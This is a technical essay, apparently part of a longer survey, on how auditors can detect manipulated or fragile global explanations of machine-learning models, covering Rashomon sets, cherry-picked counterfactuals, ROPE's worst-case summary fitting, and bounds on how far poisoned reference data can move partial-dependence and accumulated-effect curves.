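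Such calculations may understate how much similarly accurate models can differ. According to *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025), earlier methods replaced the count of errors with a smoother approximation, which tends to make the set of such models look smaller than it is. Their method counts the errors exactly and proves that it has found the extremes. They applied it to scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. On credit-card data, they allowed systems to give up 5% of the most accurate system's advantage over always predicting the most common outcome. With up to 15 non-zero coefficients, some systems predicted default as much as 18.5 percentage points more often for women, and others as much as 7.7 points more often for men. With at most nine, all the systems predicted default more often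 for women, by between 1.7 and 9.8 points.

An auditor could therefore limit a company's choice by demanding a shorter summary, though this would lower fidelity somewhat. These figures come from models fitted to true outcomes in samples of 500 people, and they varied a good deal between samples. The method should also work for summaries if the black box's outputs replace the true outcomes, but Langlade and colleagues did not test this.

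For hidden features, the range of importance matters more than the range of unfairness. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the set contains one rule that relies entirely on x₁ and another that relies entirely on x₂. An auditor who saw both would know that the data are not enough to choose between them. *CFIRE* (2025) tries to narrow the choice by building global rules only from features that local explanations mark as important for the predictions being explained. This uses information about the model beyond its outputs on the data, but any error or manipulation in the local explanations carries over to the global rules.

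### Alternatives that nobody discloses

A company that picks one summary from many may leave no trace of the others. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for counterfactual explanations, a type of local explanation, in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as earning 10,000 more. Many such changes usually exist for one person, and an explanation is cherry-picked if another ranks higher by the provider's own criterion.

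In experiments on census data, the provider generated ten candidates per person and secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor could rerun all the disclosed code. When the provider claimed to choose the candidate closest to the original input, the auditor found cases in which a closer one existed. When the provider instead claimed to choose the candidate that changed the fewest features, many candidates tied, and the auditor detected the deception for none of the first ten people and only 8 of the first 100.

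An auditor with less access has more difficulty detecting manipulation. If the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, ordinary variation between runs can exceed the effect of the manipulation. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, so the manipulated explanations looked better by that measure. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if there are no limits on the models, methods and ranking criteria that the provider may have used, because any explanation could then be the best result of some permitted procedure.

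Even full access to the disclosed procedure for producing a rule summary does not show an auditor what the provider tried and left out. A company that generates 600 rule lists, as Aïvodji and colleagues did for each dataset in 2019, can publish the code and settings behind its favourite, and an auditor who reruns the code will get the same list. The auditor also has less to examine, because a global summary is a single explanation rather than a hundred.

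Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the method, the ranking criterion and the random seeds, ideally through industry-wide standards. For rule summaries, an auditor could go further and fit the list to the model's recorded decisions without the company's help. The company could then no longer choose among equally faithful lists, although it might still influence which applicants are in the sample. But if two features always move together in that sample, even an honest auditor cannot tell from the data which one the model uses.

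## Fitting a summary against the worst shift

If two features always move together in the data, an auditor can still find out which one the model uses by querying it about applicants who aren't in the data. ROPE ("robust post hoc explanations"), a 2020 method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses such queries to fit a summary of the model. It searches for the change in the data that would make the summary match the model worst, and picks the summary that matches it best under that change.

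Suppose summary A matches the lender's model on 95% of today's applicants but only 70% after the worst permitted shift, while summary B matches it on 88% today and 84% after its own worst shift. ROPE gives up some fidelity today for protection against later shifts, so it picks B where ordinary fitting would pick A.

### One shift for the whole population

In ROPE, a shift δ is a list of amounts, one per feature, that the method adds to every applicant's record. The summary and the model then both give new answers for the changed applicants. ROPE aims to choose the summary E that minimizes

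max over δ in Δ of 𝔼ₚ[ℓ(E(x + δ), f(x + δ))],

where Δ is the shift set. If Δ contains only the zero shift, this is the ordinary recipe.

Two limits define the shift set. The sizes of the amounts may add up to at most s₀, and no single amount may be larger than δ_max:

|δ₁| + … + |δₙ| ≤ s₀, and |δᵢ| ≤ δ_max for every feature i.

Lakkaraju and colleagues arrived at these limits by starting from yes/no features. Readers often want to know what happens when a few features change, so the natural set would allow at most s₀ features to change. That set isn't convex, which makes it awkward to optimize over, so they limited the total change instead. The new set contains the old one only if δ_max is at most 1, though they state this without the condition. If s₀ = 1 and δ_max = 2, for example, the old set allows one feature to move by 2, but that exceeds the new limit on total change. The features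 also need a common scale, since a total of 1 means little if one feature is an income in dollars and another is a count of missed payments.

One reason to move everyone by the same amount is that this changes a feature's average with the smallest mean squared distance moved, as Monteiro and Loubes (2026) prove in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*. Raising everyone's income by one unit gives a mean squared distance of 1, while raising half the incomes by two units gives the same average income but a mean squared distance of 2. They use such shifts to stress-test models, for example by moving the average of one feature in US census data step by step between its 5th and 95th percentiles and recording how many people the model classifies as high earners. An auditor could run the same test on a finished summary and record its fidelity at each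 step.

### A separate worst shift for each applicant

The worst common shift can be hard to find, so ROPE minimizes a quantity that is at least as large:

max over δ of 𝔼ₚ[loss at x + δ] ≤ 𝔼ₚ[max over δ of the loss at x + δ].

The left side applies one shift to everybody, while the right side applies to each applicant the shift that is worst for them. Under any common shift, each applicant's loss is at most their worst loss, so the average loss is at most the average of the worst losses.

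The two sides can differ widely. Suppose the summary contradicts the model about one of two applicants only if incomes rise, and about the other only if incomes fall. No common shift produces more than one mismatch, so the left side is 50%, but the right side is 100%. A low value on the right guarantees robustness to every common shift in the set, but a high value doesn't prove that the summary is fragile, so ROPE may reject a summary that would have been good enough.

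Minimizing the right side protects against common shifts and also against every other population that someone could create by moving each applicant separately within the limits. The right side is the usual objective of adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst small change in each input. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats this training as a special case of distributionally robust optimization with Wasserstein distance.

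Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that a summary with a low value on the right responds to single features much as the model does. Let the outputs be numbers, such as approval probabilities, and let the loss be the absolute difference between them. Suppose the right side is at most ε. Change one feature by a permitted amount and call the altered applicant x′. Then

𝔼ₚ |[E(x′) − E(x)] − [f(x′) − f(x)]| ≤ 2ε.

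This holds because the terms can be regrouped as [E(x′) − f(x′)] − [E(x) − f(x)]. The first bracket is the summary's error after a permitted shift, and the second is its error without a shift, which the set also permits. Each has an average size of at most ε.

If ε is 0.03 and the summary's average approval probability rises by 0.10 when incomes go up, the model's rises by between 0.04 and 0.16. If ε is 0.06, the model's change could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.22, so the reader can't be sure whether it rises or falls. Ordinary fidelity, however high, doesn't limit the model's change in this way.

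### Two features that are always equal

In the example from the previous section, x₁ and x₂ are standard normal and always equal. The model tests whether x₂ ≥ 0, and the wrong summary tests whether x₁ ≥ 0. Let s₀ and δ_max both be 1.

The worst common shift adds 0.5 to x₁ and subtracts 0.5 from x₂. The summary and the model then disagree about everyone whose original value was between −0.5 and 0.5, which is about 38% of people. If each person can have a separate shift, moving one feature by up to 1 can create a disagreement about anyone whose original value was between −1 and 1, which is about 68% of people.

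| Data | Error of the wrong summary | Error of the correct summary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Worst common shift | 38% | 0% |
| Worst shift for each person | 68% | 0% |
| Independent features | 50% | 0% |

Lakkaraju and colleagues motivate ROPE with a change that makes correlated features independent. A common shift cannot produce this change, because adding fixed amounts to x₁ and x₂ leaves their correlation at exactly 1. Separate shifts can weaken the correlation, but they cannot make the features independent here either. They keep x₁ and x₂ within 1 of each other, while two independent standard normal features differ by more than 1 about 48% of the time.

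The objective still favours the correct summary, and would do so with a much smaller shift set. With both limits at 0.1, the wrong summary has an error of 8% under separate shifts and the correct one has none. So if a readable and nearly perfect summary exists, the set doesn't have to contain the shift that worries the reader. But if every readable summary makes mistakes, a few percentage points of extra error may not rule out the wrong feature.

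### Linear summaries

ROPE fits linear summaries by gradient descent. At each step it takes an applicant from the data, looks for the shift that would increase the mismatch most, and adjusts the summary's coefficients to reduce the mismatch at the shifted point. To find the shift, it approximates the loss by a straight line around the applicant. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, the problem becomes

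maximize g · δ, subject to δ in Δ.

This is a linear program, because both the goal and the limits are linear. For this shift set, one can solve it by hand by allocating the total shift to the features with the largest gradients first, ignoring sign. Suppose g is (3, −2, 1), s₀ is 1.5 and δ_max is 1. The first feature has the largest gradient, so it shifts by the full 1. The second shifts by the remaining 0.5, in the negative direction because its gradient is negative, and the third does not shift. The resulting shift, (1, −0.5, 0), increases the approximate loss by 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. In the paper, s₀ is a whole number. With s₀ = 2, the shift would be (1, −1, 0) and the increase would be 5.

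The loss compares the summary with the model, so its gradient depends on the gradients of both. An auditor who can only submit queries has to estimate the model's gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes 24 queries per step for a model with 23 features. This estimate may not help for ensembles of decision trees, because their gradients are zero almost everywhere. The search would then be guided only by the summary's coefficients, so it would not shift a feature that the model uses but the summary ignores. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on tree ensembles but do not explain how they obtained the gradients.

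The straight-line approximation can also miss the worst shift if the model's output jumps or curves sharply within the limits. The fitted summary then looks more robust than it is. In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) also object that ROPE considers only linear shifts, that adversarial training can be slow and sometimes unstable, and that the method seems to suit mainly tabular data.

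### Rule sets

Gradient descent doesn't work for rule sets, so ROPE adapts MUSE, a method from *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). Lakkaraju and Bastani also built their misleading summaries on MUSE.

In a MUSE summary, outer conditions describe groups, such as applicants under 30, and inner rules describe the model's decisions within each group. Readers can choose which features appear in the outer conditions. The algorithm collects common combinations of conditions from the data and searches for a short set of rules that rarely disagrees with the model, covers many people, and has little overlap. It does all of this on one fixed dataset, so the summary has no protection against a shift.

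ROPE keeps two of these goals and maximizes

λ · coverage − disagreement,

with a limit on the number of rules. Coverage is the share of applicants to whom at least one rule applies, and λ is 5 in the experiments. To measure disagreement, ROPE draws k random shifts from the shift set. It counts a rule as wrong about an applicant if the rule applies to that applicant and the model contradicts it after at least one of the shifts.

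This measure takes a shortcut by checking the rule's condition on the original applicant but using the model's decision on the shifted one. Suppose the lender's model approves anyone who earns at least 30,000, and one of the sampled shifts subtracts 5,000 from income. An applicant who earns 32,000 satisfies the correct rule, "approve if income is at least 30,000". The shift lowers their income to 27,000 and the model rejects them, so ROPE counts the rule as wrong, even though the rule would not have applied at 27,000.

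A rule that refused the same applicant would also count as wrong, because the model approves at 32,000 and above. Either decision counts as wrong for anyone within 5,000 of the cutoff. By this measure, a summary that puts the cutoff at 26,000 or 34,000 scores as well as one that puts it at 30,000.

The shortcut also removes ROPE's advantage in the example with two equal features. On the original data, a rule about x₁ and a rule about x₂ apply to exactly the same people, and the model's outputs after each shift don't depend on the rule. With enough sampled shifts, ROPE's algorithm for rule sets therefore gives both the wrong and the correct summary a disagreement of 68%, even though the theory that motivates ROPE favours the correct feature.

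Lakkaraju and colleagues took the shortcut to make the search tractable. The shortcut makes the score submodular, meaning that a new rule adds less to a large set than to a small one. Finding the best set is still NP-hard, so ROPE uses a local search. The search starts with the best single rule, then deletes or exchanges rules as long as this improves the score by more than a tiny factor. It sets the result aside, repeats the process on the remaining candidates, and keeps the better of the two sets.

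This search is guaranteed to reach almost a quarter of the best possible score, or about a fifth with MUSE's three constraints. But the guarantee applies to a score that includes a large constant, added to keep it from becoming negative. In MUSE, the constant for the disagreement term is the number of applicants times the number of candidate rules. With 100 candidate conditions at each level, there are 10,000 candidate rules, so the constant for 1,000 applicants is 10 million. The guarantee therefore ensures almost nothing about fidelity, because ten rules can be wrong about 1,000 applicants at most 10,000 times, and even the worst possible set of ten gets 99.9% of the maximum on that term.

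Sampling can also miss the worst shift. Suppose a summary of a model with 30 features fails only when one particular feature decreases, and each sample moves one random feature up or down. Each sample has a 1 in 60 chance of finding the failure. Twenty samples would all miss it 71% of the time, and a hundred would all miss it 19% of the time. An attacker who can query the model and the summary can search for the failure instead of choosing shifts at random.

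### Tests on natural shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 hospital patients. The bail records came from two states, the student records from two school districts and the patient records from two California counties. They fitted each summary on data from one place and measured its fidelity in both. The main black box was a five-layer neural network.

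They compared ROPE with MUSE and with global versions of SHAP and LIME. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs near that input, and the global versions combine several such local models. Some versions of ROPE also use several models. They divide the data into clusters, fit a robust summary to each, and apply the summary whose cluster centre is closest to a new input. Each cell below gives fidelity on the original data, then on the shifted data.

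| Method | Bail | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
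| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The single logistic model lost the least fidelity, between 0% and 3.3% of its original value, but its fidelity was low to begin with. On the shifted bail data it matched the network on 59% of defendants, while SHAP matched it on 66%. On the student data it never got above 57%. Since the network gives one of two labels, always answering with its more common label would match it at least half the time. The percentage drop alone is therefore a poor measure of success.

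The rule sets are a fairer test of worst-case fitting, because ROPE's algorithm modifies MUSE's. On shifted data, ROPE's single rule set beat MUSE by 2 points on bail, 12 on students and 8 on patients. Lakkaraju and colleagues repeated the experiment with boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines, and the rule set beat MUSE on shifted data in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the original data, it was less faithful than MUSE in eleven of the twelve. Lakkaraju and colleagues claim in their abstract that ROPE in general gains robustness without sacrificing fidelity, but this is true only of the versions with several models.

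Those versions performed best on shifted data for every black box and dataset, but a reader has to understand several summaries and know which one applies to whom. Part of their gain could also come from the clustering rather than the worst-case fitting, because the experiments don't include ordinary logistic models or rule sets fitted to the same clusters. For support vector machines, even the single ROPE summaries beat LIME, SHAP and MUSE on all three shifted datasets, with fidelities from 0.79 to 0.86.

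A simple summary may be unable to match a complicated model everywhere, however it is fitted. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity score stayed stable for the highest incomes but fell to 0.289 for the lowest, where the network's behaviour was highly nonlinear. Worst-case fitting could have given the low-income cases more weight, but a linear surrogate still can't fit a strongly curved function well.

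Low fidelity also weakens ROPE's assurance about single features. On the bail data, the single rule set disagreed with the network on 36% of defendants before any shift. With the two labels coded as 0 and 1, ε was at least 0.36, so the bound of 2ε was at least 0.72. A reader can learn little from such a loose bound about how the network responds to one feature.

Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report their values of s₀ and δ_max or how many shifts they sampled, so readers cannot tell whether the differences between the two states, districts or counties fell within the shift set. The tests show that ROPE summaries transferred well across three natural shifts, but they do not show that the summaries withstood the worst shift of a known size.

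### Synthetic shifts, known models and noise

Natural shifts change many things at once, so Lakkaraju and colleagues also changed correlations, averages and variances separately in synthetic data, averaging the results over 100 runs. When correlations changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity, while MUSE lost the most and LIME and SHAP lost almost as much. When averages changed, LIME and SHAP came closer to ROPE. The result for correlations is encouraging because common shifts leave correlations unchanged. However, the labels in these datasets were random, so the networks had learned only noise and may not behave like a useful model.

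To test whether ROPE's explanations reflect how a black box makes its predictions, the researchers used interpretable models as the black boxes. They trained these models on data from one place, built explanations with data from the other, and measured how closely the explanations resembled the models. When the black box was a logistic regression on the bail data, its coefficients were a distance of 2.69 from those of the single ROPE model, 4.28 from SHAP's and 4.37 from LIME's. When the black box was a rule set, ROPE's single rule set shared 6.2 rules and 15.9 features with it, compared with 4.4 rules and 11.8 features for MUSE.

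These results suggest that ROPE finds the right features more often than its competitors. But the paper doesn't give the total number of rules in the black box, so we can't tell what share of them ROPE recovered. The logistic comparison also leaves out an obvious competitor, ordinary logistic regression. Fitted to the probabilities from another logistic regression, it should recover that model's coefficients almost exactly, as long as the features aren't perfectly correlated.

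When the black box was a separate logistic regression for each cluster, the single ROPE model did only slightly better than SHAP (4.73 against 4.96). The version with several models reached 2.93.

In the last experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the stability of explanations by adding a small amount of random noise to synthetic data, building a second explanation and comparing it with the first. This test was also weaker than an attack because the noise was random. Pairs of ROPE explanations were 18% to 21% more similar than pairs from the other methods.

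Lakkaraju and colleagues left attacks on ROPE to future work, and there appears to be no published attack or independent replication since. Other researchers have adopted ROPE's way of measuring robustness. In an online catalogue of explanation metrics, DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, recommends comparing a surrogate's agreement with the black box before and after a perturbation, with a smaller difference counted as better. Like the percentage drop, this difference needs to be reported alongside fidelity.

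### Changes in who is in the data

ROPE's shift set includes changes to applicants' features but not the removal or reweighting of applicants. An attacker who knows which people a summary gets wrong can add more like them. On the bail data, the single rule set failed to match the model's predictions for 36% of defendants, so its fidelity would be zero on a file containing only those defendants.

Even without special fitting, a summary's fidelity can fall only slightly under a small reweighting. The probability of any event, including a mismatch between summary and model, can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is at most 0.10, a summary with 95% fidelity on the old data has at least 85% on the new data. This limit applies to any kind of shift, provided the summary and model stay fixed.

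A defender who expects the proportions of known groups to change can instead maximize fidelity in the worst-served group. Suppose a summary matches the lender's model on 97% of men and 85% of women. If the people within each group stay the same, fidelity stays between 85% and 97% for any mix of men and women, so raising the lower figure raises the guaranteed minimum.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such differences between groups in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They explained neural networks and logistic regressions with shallow decision trees and with generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The gap was largest for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. The additive model's fidelity was 13.5 points below its average in the worst-served racial group, and the tree's was 11.5 points below.

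They then duplicated records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size, and fitted the trees again. This didn't reduce the gaps significantly in every case, and for a logistic regression on hospital data, it increased the gap substantially. One likely reason is that the group with the lowest fidelity wasn't always the smallest, so equal weights didn't always help the group that needed it. A method that gave extra weight to the errors did better with LIME's local explanations. It narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of four datasets, although gaps of one or two points remained.

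### Uneven shifts and exact solutions

An attacker might also move a few applicants a long way and leave the rest alone. According to Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, attacks on single inputs usually assume the same limit for every input, whereas an attack on the distribution can spread its changes unevenly. In the example with two equal features, an attacker who can move each person by at most 1 can produce a mismatch on at most 68% of people. If the limit of 1 applied only to the average distance moved, the attacker could produce a mismatch on everyone, because the average distance to the cutoff is only about 0.8.

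Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train prediction models against changes of this kind. Their method penalizes the attacker for how far it moves the inputs instead of setting a hard limit for each one. For losses that change smoothly, it also gives a certificate for the model's average loss on the population. ROPE takes worst-case training from this line of work but provides no certificate.

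In *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) fit decision trees without sampling or straight-line approximations. They consider data with whole-number or categorical features, such as survey answers, and give each possible change to an answer a weight. An attacker can change different people's answers in different ways as long as the total weight of the changes stays within a limit. The algorithm finds the best tree against a list of damaging changes, searches for the worst new change against that tree, adds it to the list and repeats until it has solved the problem exactly. The resulting trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy under shifts by up to 4.85%, compared with optimal trees that ignore shifts.

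These trees predict true outcomes, which the method holds fixed when the features change. That is reasonable if a person misreports their income on a form, since the error doesn't affect whether they repay a loan. Holding the output fixed would be wrong for an explanation, because the lender's model may make a different prediction for the new income. To fit a summary this way, the solver would have to query the model about every changed record it considers. It would also have to keep the tree small, since exact methods need a lot of computation as trees and datasets grow.

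A defender could also fit a summary as usual and then establish where it holds. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) does this for local explanations. Its method uses only queries to look for the largest box around an input within which the explanation keeps a required level of fidelity, with a probabilistic guarantee. A global version would have to certify such regions across the whole population.

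The strictest approach requires the summary to be functionally equivalent to the model, either everywhere or within some region. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls such summaries faithful surrogates. No shift within the region can reduce their fidelity, so the size of the shift doesn't have to be guessed. The drawback is usually length, because a summary that reproduces every decision of a complicated model may be too long to read. The survey also describes hybrid models, which use a readable model in one region and a black box elsewhere. In the readable region, the rules are the model, so they match it under any shift that keeps applicants in that region.

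## Bounds on how far feature-effect curves can move

A curve of average effects can't reproduce every decision of a model, because it averages over all features except one. A defender can instead aim for output stability by bounding how far the curve could move if someone changed the reference data. Short proofs give these bounds for three common kinds of curve.

### Three curves for one feature

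Let x be an income and let R stand for everything else in an applicant's record. The curves are

PD(x) = 𝔼[f(x, R)], with R taken from all applicants;

CD(x) = 𝔼[f(x, R) | income = x];

ALE(x) = ∫ 𝔼[∂f(z, R)/∂z | income = z] dz, from the lowest income up to x.

The first section introduced the partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves. The ALE formula adds up slopes, while the earlier description divided incomes into small bins. Conditional dependence (CD), unlike PD, averages only over people who actually earn x or, in a finite dataset, close to it.

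Suppose a model ignores income and gives applicants an approval probability of 0.9 if their debts are low and 0.3 if their debts are high. Half the applicants earn 20,000 and half earn 60,000. Debts are low for 80% of the high earners and 20% of the low earners.

| Curve for income | At 20,000 | At 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conditional dependence | 0.42 | 0.78 |
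| Accumulated local effects | 0 | 0 |

The conditional curve rises even though the model never uses income, because high earners tend to have low debts. If a data supplier rearranged the file so that income and debts were independent, the conditional curve would flatten to 0.60. The partial-dependence curve would not move, because it depends only on the distribution of the other features.

### Poisoning partial dependence

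*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) showed that an attacker can change a partial-dependence curve by editing the reference data, without changing the model. Its genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered copies of the dataset. In each round it swaps columns between copies, adds random noise to the values, computes the curve from every copy and favours the copies that best meet the attacker's goal. The attacker can aim for a particular shape, such as a rising curve in place of a falling one, or for the greatest distance from the original curve. The algorithm never edits the feature on the horizontal axis, and it needs only the model's outputs. A faster version for neural networks uses gradients.

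The researchers tested the attack on a synthetic regression problem and on records of heart patients. Neural networks, support vector machines and deep decision trees had the most vulnerable curves, while random forests were robust. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, became more vulnerable as the number of trees grew. The researchers attribute the difference to variance, because random forests average many trees and so make steadier predictions. Irrelevant features also tended to help the attacker. When they added eight columns of noise to the heart data before training, the squared distance that the attack could move the curve of a network with three layers of 32 neurons grew more than fivefold.

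In one scenario, an auditor uses partial dependence to check whether a support vector machine takes a patient's sex into account. The attacker could edit three other columns to make the curve about 0.5 for both sexes, which hides the dependence, or to raise it to about 0.7 for one sex, which exaggerates it. The change in each column, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance (0 for identical distributions), averaged below 0.03 in both cases.

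The attack assumes that the auditor has no access to the original data. The datasets were small, and the algorithm changed only continuous features. Even when a random forest resists this search, a damaging dataset may still exist, and ruling one out would require a bound on how far the curve can move.

### A limit based on total variation distance

Baniecki and colleagues proved such bounds in 2024. Let p and p′ be the distributions of R before and after a shift, and suppose that f always lies between −B and B. The change in partial dependence at x is

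|∫ f(x, r) (p(r) − p′(r)) dr| ≤ B ∫ |p(r) − p′(r)| dr = 2B · TV(p, p′).

The first step replaces f with its largest possible absolute value. The second uses the fact that the total variation distance, TV, is half the area between the two densities. The same argument works for conditional dependence, except that p and p′ then describe only the people who earn x.

For a probability of approval, B is 1 and the limit is 2 · TV, which is twice as large as necessary. Subtracting ½ from every prediction lowers both curves by ½, so the difference between them stays the same. The centred predictions lie between −½ and ½, so B becomes ½ and the limit becomes TV. More generally, if the predictions lie between a and b, the limit is (b − a) · TV.

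In the toy model from the first section, the curve's value at x₁ = 1 is the probability that x₂ is positive. If x₂ is uniformly distributed, widening its range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 3] raises that value from 0.5 to 0.75. The old distribution has all of its probability between −1 and 1 and the new one has only half there, so the distance between them is 0.5.

| New range of x₂ | Distance from the old distribution | Original limit | Centred limit | Actual change at x₁ = 1 |
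|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −1 to 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row reaches the centred limit exactly, so nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the model or the shift.

A bound is uninformative when it allows every value the curve could take anyway. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, a curve at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, so the original bound becomes uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25, and the centred bound once it reaches 0.5.

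The inequality also gives a minimum distance between distributions when the partial dependences are known. In the scenario with the support vector machine, two manipulated files gave partial dependences of about 0.5 and 0.7 for the same sex. The files' distributions were therefore at least about 0.2 apart, so at least one of them was about 0.1 or more from the original. The average distance per column understates these distances because it ignores changes in how features occur together.

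### Limits on the shape of a curve

Readers usually care more about whether a curve rises or falls than about its height. The rise from 20,000 to 60,000 is the average of f(60,000, R) − f(20,000, R) over the reference data. If this difference lies between 0.05 and 0.15 for every possible applicant, the curve rises by between 0.05 and 0.15 for any reference data. This range is 0.10 wide, so a shift of distance 0.2 can change the rise by at most 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02.

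If income adds the same amount to every applicant's prediction, the range is zero. An attacker can then raise or lower the whole curve but can't change its shape. Only interactions, where the effect of income depends on other features, make the shape vulnerable.

The synthetic problem in the 2021 attack has one such interaction. Its true formula contains the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂), and the attacker targets the curve for x₁. The curve is flat if every x₂ is 0, but if every x₂ is 1, it rises by 10 and falls back as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. Changing the other three features that matter would only shift the curve up or down. This is why the attack normally subtracts each curve's average before comparing curves, since without that step it mostly moved them vertically.

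A defender who can query the model could plot the rise separately for many applicants, including some who aren't in the supplied file. If the rises hardly differ, the curve's shape is probably safe. But a finite number of queries can't prove this for a black box, because an untested applicant may have a very different rise.

### Replacing some of the rows

If an attacker replaces m of the n rows in a file, the total variation distance between the original and altered data is at most m/n. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, partial dependence therefore moves by at most m/n at every point. For example, replacing 50 of 1,000 applicants moves it by at most 0.05, because partial dependence averages 1,000 predictions and each new row changes one of them by at most 1. Deleting m of the n rows has the same limit, and adding m rows to a file of n has the limit m/(n + m).

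Chance also moves the curve. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of a partial-dependence estimate from fresh data is the variance of f(x, R) divided by n, the number of rows. For predictions between 0 and 1, the standard error is therefore at most 1/(2√n), or 0.016 for 1,000 rows and 0.0016 for 100,000. An attacker who controls 5% of the rows can move the curve by up to 0.05 at either sample size, so collecting more data reduces the standard error but doesn't protect against a fixed share of bad rows.

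Conditional dependence has much weaker protection. If only 40 of the 1,000 applicants earn close to 60,000, replacing 20 of them can move the curve by 0.5 at that point. An attacker could also leave those 40 in place and replace 50 other applicants with people who earn 60,000. The average at that income would then cover 90 people, and the 50 new ones could move it by up to 50/90, or 0.56.

The limit m/n is also useless against small edits to every row. As the example of adding 1 to every income showed, such an edit can have the maximum total variation distance of 1. A smooth model allows another limit. Suppose f is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If the attacker moves each row's other features by at most ε, each prediction changes by at most Lε, and so does partial dependence. An attacker who does both can move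 the curve by at most

m/n + Lε.

With 50 of 1,000 rows replaced, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.055. No finite L exists for a decision tree because its output jumps. A tiny edit to every row could change every prediction if all applicants were close to a jump.

### Accumulated effects

Baniecki and colleagues also use a Lipschitz constant to limit accumulated local effects. If f is Lipschitz, its slope lies between −L and L. The earlier argument then shows that the average slope at each income changes by at most 2L times the total variation distance there. Adding up the changes gives

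|ALE(x) − ALE′(x)| ≤ 2L · (x − x_min) · D,

where D is the largest distance, at any income up to x, between the old and new distributions of the other features among people with that income.

Suppose the approval probability changes by at most 0.1 for every 10,000 of income, and D is 0.1. The limit is 2 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.1 at 50,000 above the lowest income, and 0.2 at 100,000 above it. The limit grows with income because the curve at each point adds up all the changes before it, whereas the limit for partial dependence is the same at every income. If the model never lowers the approval probability as income rises, its slopes lie between 0 and L, and centring them halves the limit.

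The bound is again uninformative for decision trees and their ensembles. It can also be hard to use for other models, because L is often difficult to calculate and an auditor who sees only the model's outputs can't establish it.

The binned version works for trees, but a small share of bad rows can change it greatly. Suppose 1,000 applicants are split into 20 bins of 50, and the change in prediction across a bin can be anywhere from −1 to 1. By replacing all 50 people in one bin, an attacker could in principle change that bin's average by 2, which would shift the curve by 2 everywhere to the right. More generally, if an attacker replaces m of n rows but keeps the number in each of K equal bins the same, the curve can move by at most 2mK/n, which is 2K times the limit for partial dependence. The curve can move less for smooth models, because their predictions change little across a narrow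 bin.

Heiß and colleagues find that, with K equal bins and n rows of data, the main part of the variance in estimates of accumulated local effects shrinks as K/n instead of 1/n. In simulations with 10 to a million rows, the error was closer to K/n for small samples and approached 1/n for large ones. For a feature without interactions, the error was negligible once there were as many rows as bins. They leave shifts between the training data and the reference data to future work.

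### Attacks measured against the limits

Baniecki and colleagues compared attacks on neural networks with the theoretical limits. They used the Pima diabetes data (768 rows), the HELOC credit records and a synthetic dataset of 5,000 rows. For each network they chose the most important feature, the least important and one in between, and examined each feature's curve at low, middle and high values.

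As a baseline, the random changes added noise of five strengths to two of the most important other features. The genetic algorithm made adversarial changes to the same features to push the curve towards 0 or 1. It ran for 200 rounds on 100 copies of the dataset and replaced any value outside the feature's original range.

The attack worked much better on the Pima data than on the synthetic data. On average, partial dependence was more stable than conditional dependence. One likely reason is that each conditional average uses only a small part of the data. The Pima test set was too small for reliable conditional estimates, so the researchers used the training set instead.

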